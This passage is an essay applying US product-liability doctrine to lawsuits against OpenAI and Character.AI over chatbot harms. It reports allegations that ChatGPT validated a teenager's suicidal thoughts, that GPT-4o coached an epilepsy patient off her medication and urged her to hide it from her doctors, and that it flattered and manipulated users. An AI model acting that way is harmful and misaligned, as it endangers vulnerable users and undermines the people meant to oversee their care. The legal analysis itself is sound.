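*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows how the rule works. A man saw a prominent warning not to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of someone being thrown into the air by an explosion. He mounted it anyway, and the explosion left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design that competitors already sold. The Texas Supreme Court followed comment l and upheld the verdict against the manufacturer. In AI terms, the man had the literacy he needed, but it did not prevent his injury.

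Warnings still matter under comment l. A warning is normally enough if no safer design is reasonable, and Ausness, in *When Warnings Alone Won't Do*, describes an adequate warning as one factor for the jury to consider. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article on the new rules, most people who claim that a design was defective must show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed when the maker sold the product.

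Claims about missing warnings have been easier to make. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the third Restatement, call this area "a doctrine in distress" because such claims can reach a jury on little more than rhetoric. After an accident, anyone can say that a bigger warning would have prevented it. An experiment could test that claim for a chatbot by showing some users the bigger warning and others the old one.

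### Misuse or bad design?

People who blame ChatGPT for deaths and injuries are asking American courts to apply product law to it. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that the chatbot had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied the allegations and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also tells users in its terms of use not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

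This defence raises the same issue as the objection that AI literacy shifts blame to users. Product law usually expects makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, which weakens the defence for medical questions. OpenAI itself said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

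The suit IBTimes UK describes is the closest of these cases to the misreadings researchers study. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o designed a schedule for stopping her seizure medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. They sued on 27 October 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

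The family cites OpenAI's own Model Spec to show that a safer design was possible. Under the Spec, the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm rule that users can't override, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The family argues that OpenAI could have set an equally firm limit on advice about prescription drugs.

The comparison shows that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule, but it doesn't show that the model would have followed it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when GPT-4o began flattering its users. A complete ban on prescription advice would also block sound answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about changing a dose, and 990 of the answers are sound and 10 are dangerous. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does more than 99 times as much harm as a sound one does good. That is plausible for seizure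 medication but much less so for hay fever tablets. A narrower rule, against helping anyone stop a prescribed drug without a doctor, might prevent most of the harm and block fewer sound answers.

OpenAI responded that the case involved an older model, that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The last point is a warning, and under comment l a warning does not replace a reasonable safer design. The point about newer models could help the family, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available alongside GPT-5. The family would still need evidence that GPT-5 would have answered Wan differently and that the schedule caused her death.

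Her parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court held OpenAI to a doctor's standard, the user would bear much less of the duty, since patients aren't expected to check their doctor's reasoning.

Other suits make broader claims about design. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three filed in October 2026. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the complaint describes ChatGPT as designed to maximise engagement, with safeguards too weak for young people. The other two plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT manipulated them for months and caused them to develop psychosis. Some cases have little to do with misreading, such as one man's allegation that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him.

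These remain allegations. When IBTimes UK reported on the Wan case, OpenAI had not yet answered it in court, and the case was joining a coordinated group of product-liability claims over GPT-4o. Black Enterprise, citing Reuters, reports that eight states have filed their own suits over harm to ChatGPT users.

Many of the private suits are in California, whose courts don't simply follow the third Restatement. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), people can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They can also win by showing that the design caused their injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under this second test, OpenAI, which has the test results and the conversation records, would have to produce more of the evidence about safer designs.

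Courts must also decide whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, go ahead on the basis that its app was a product. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the design was defective.
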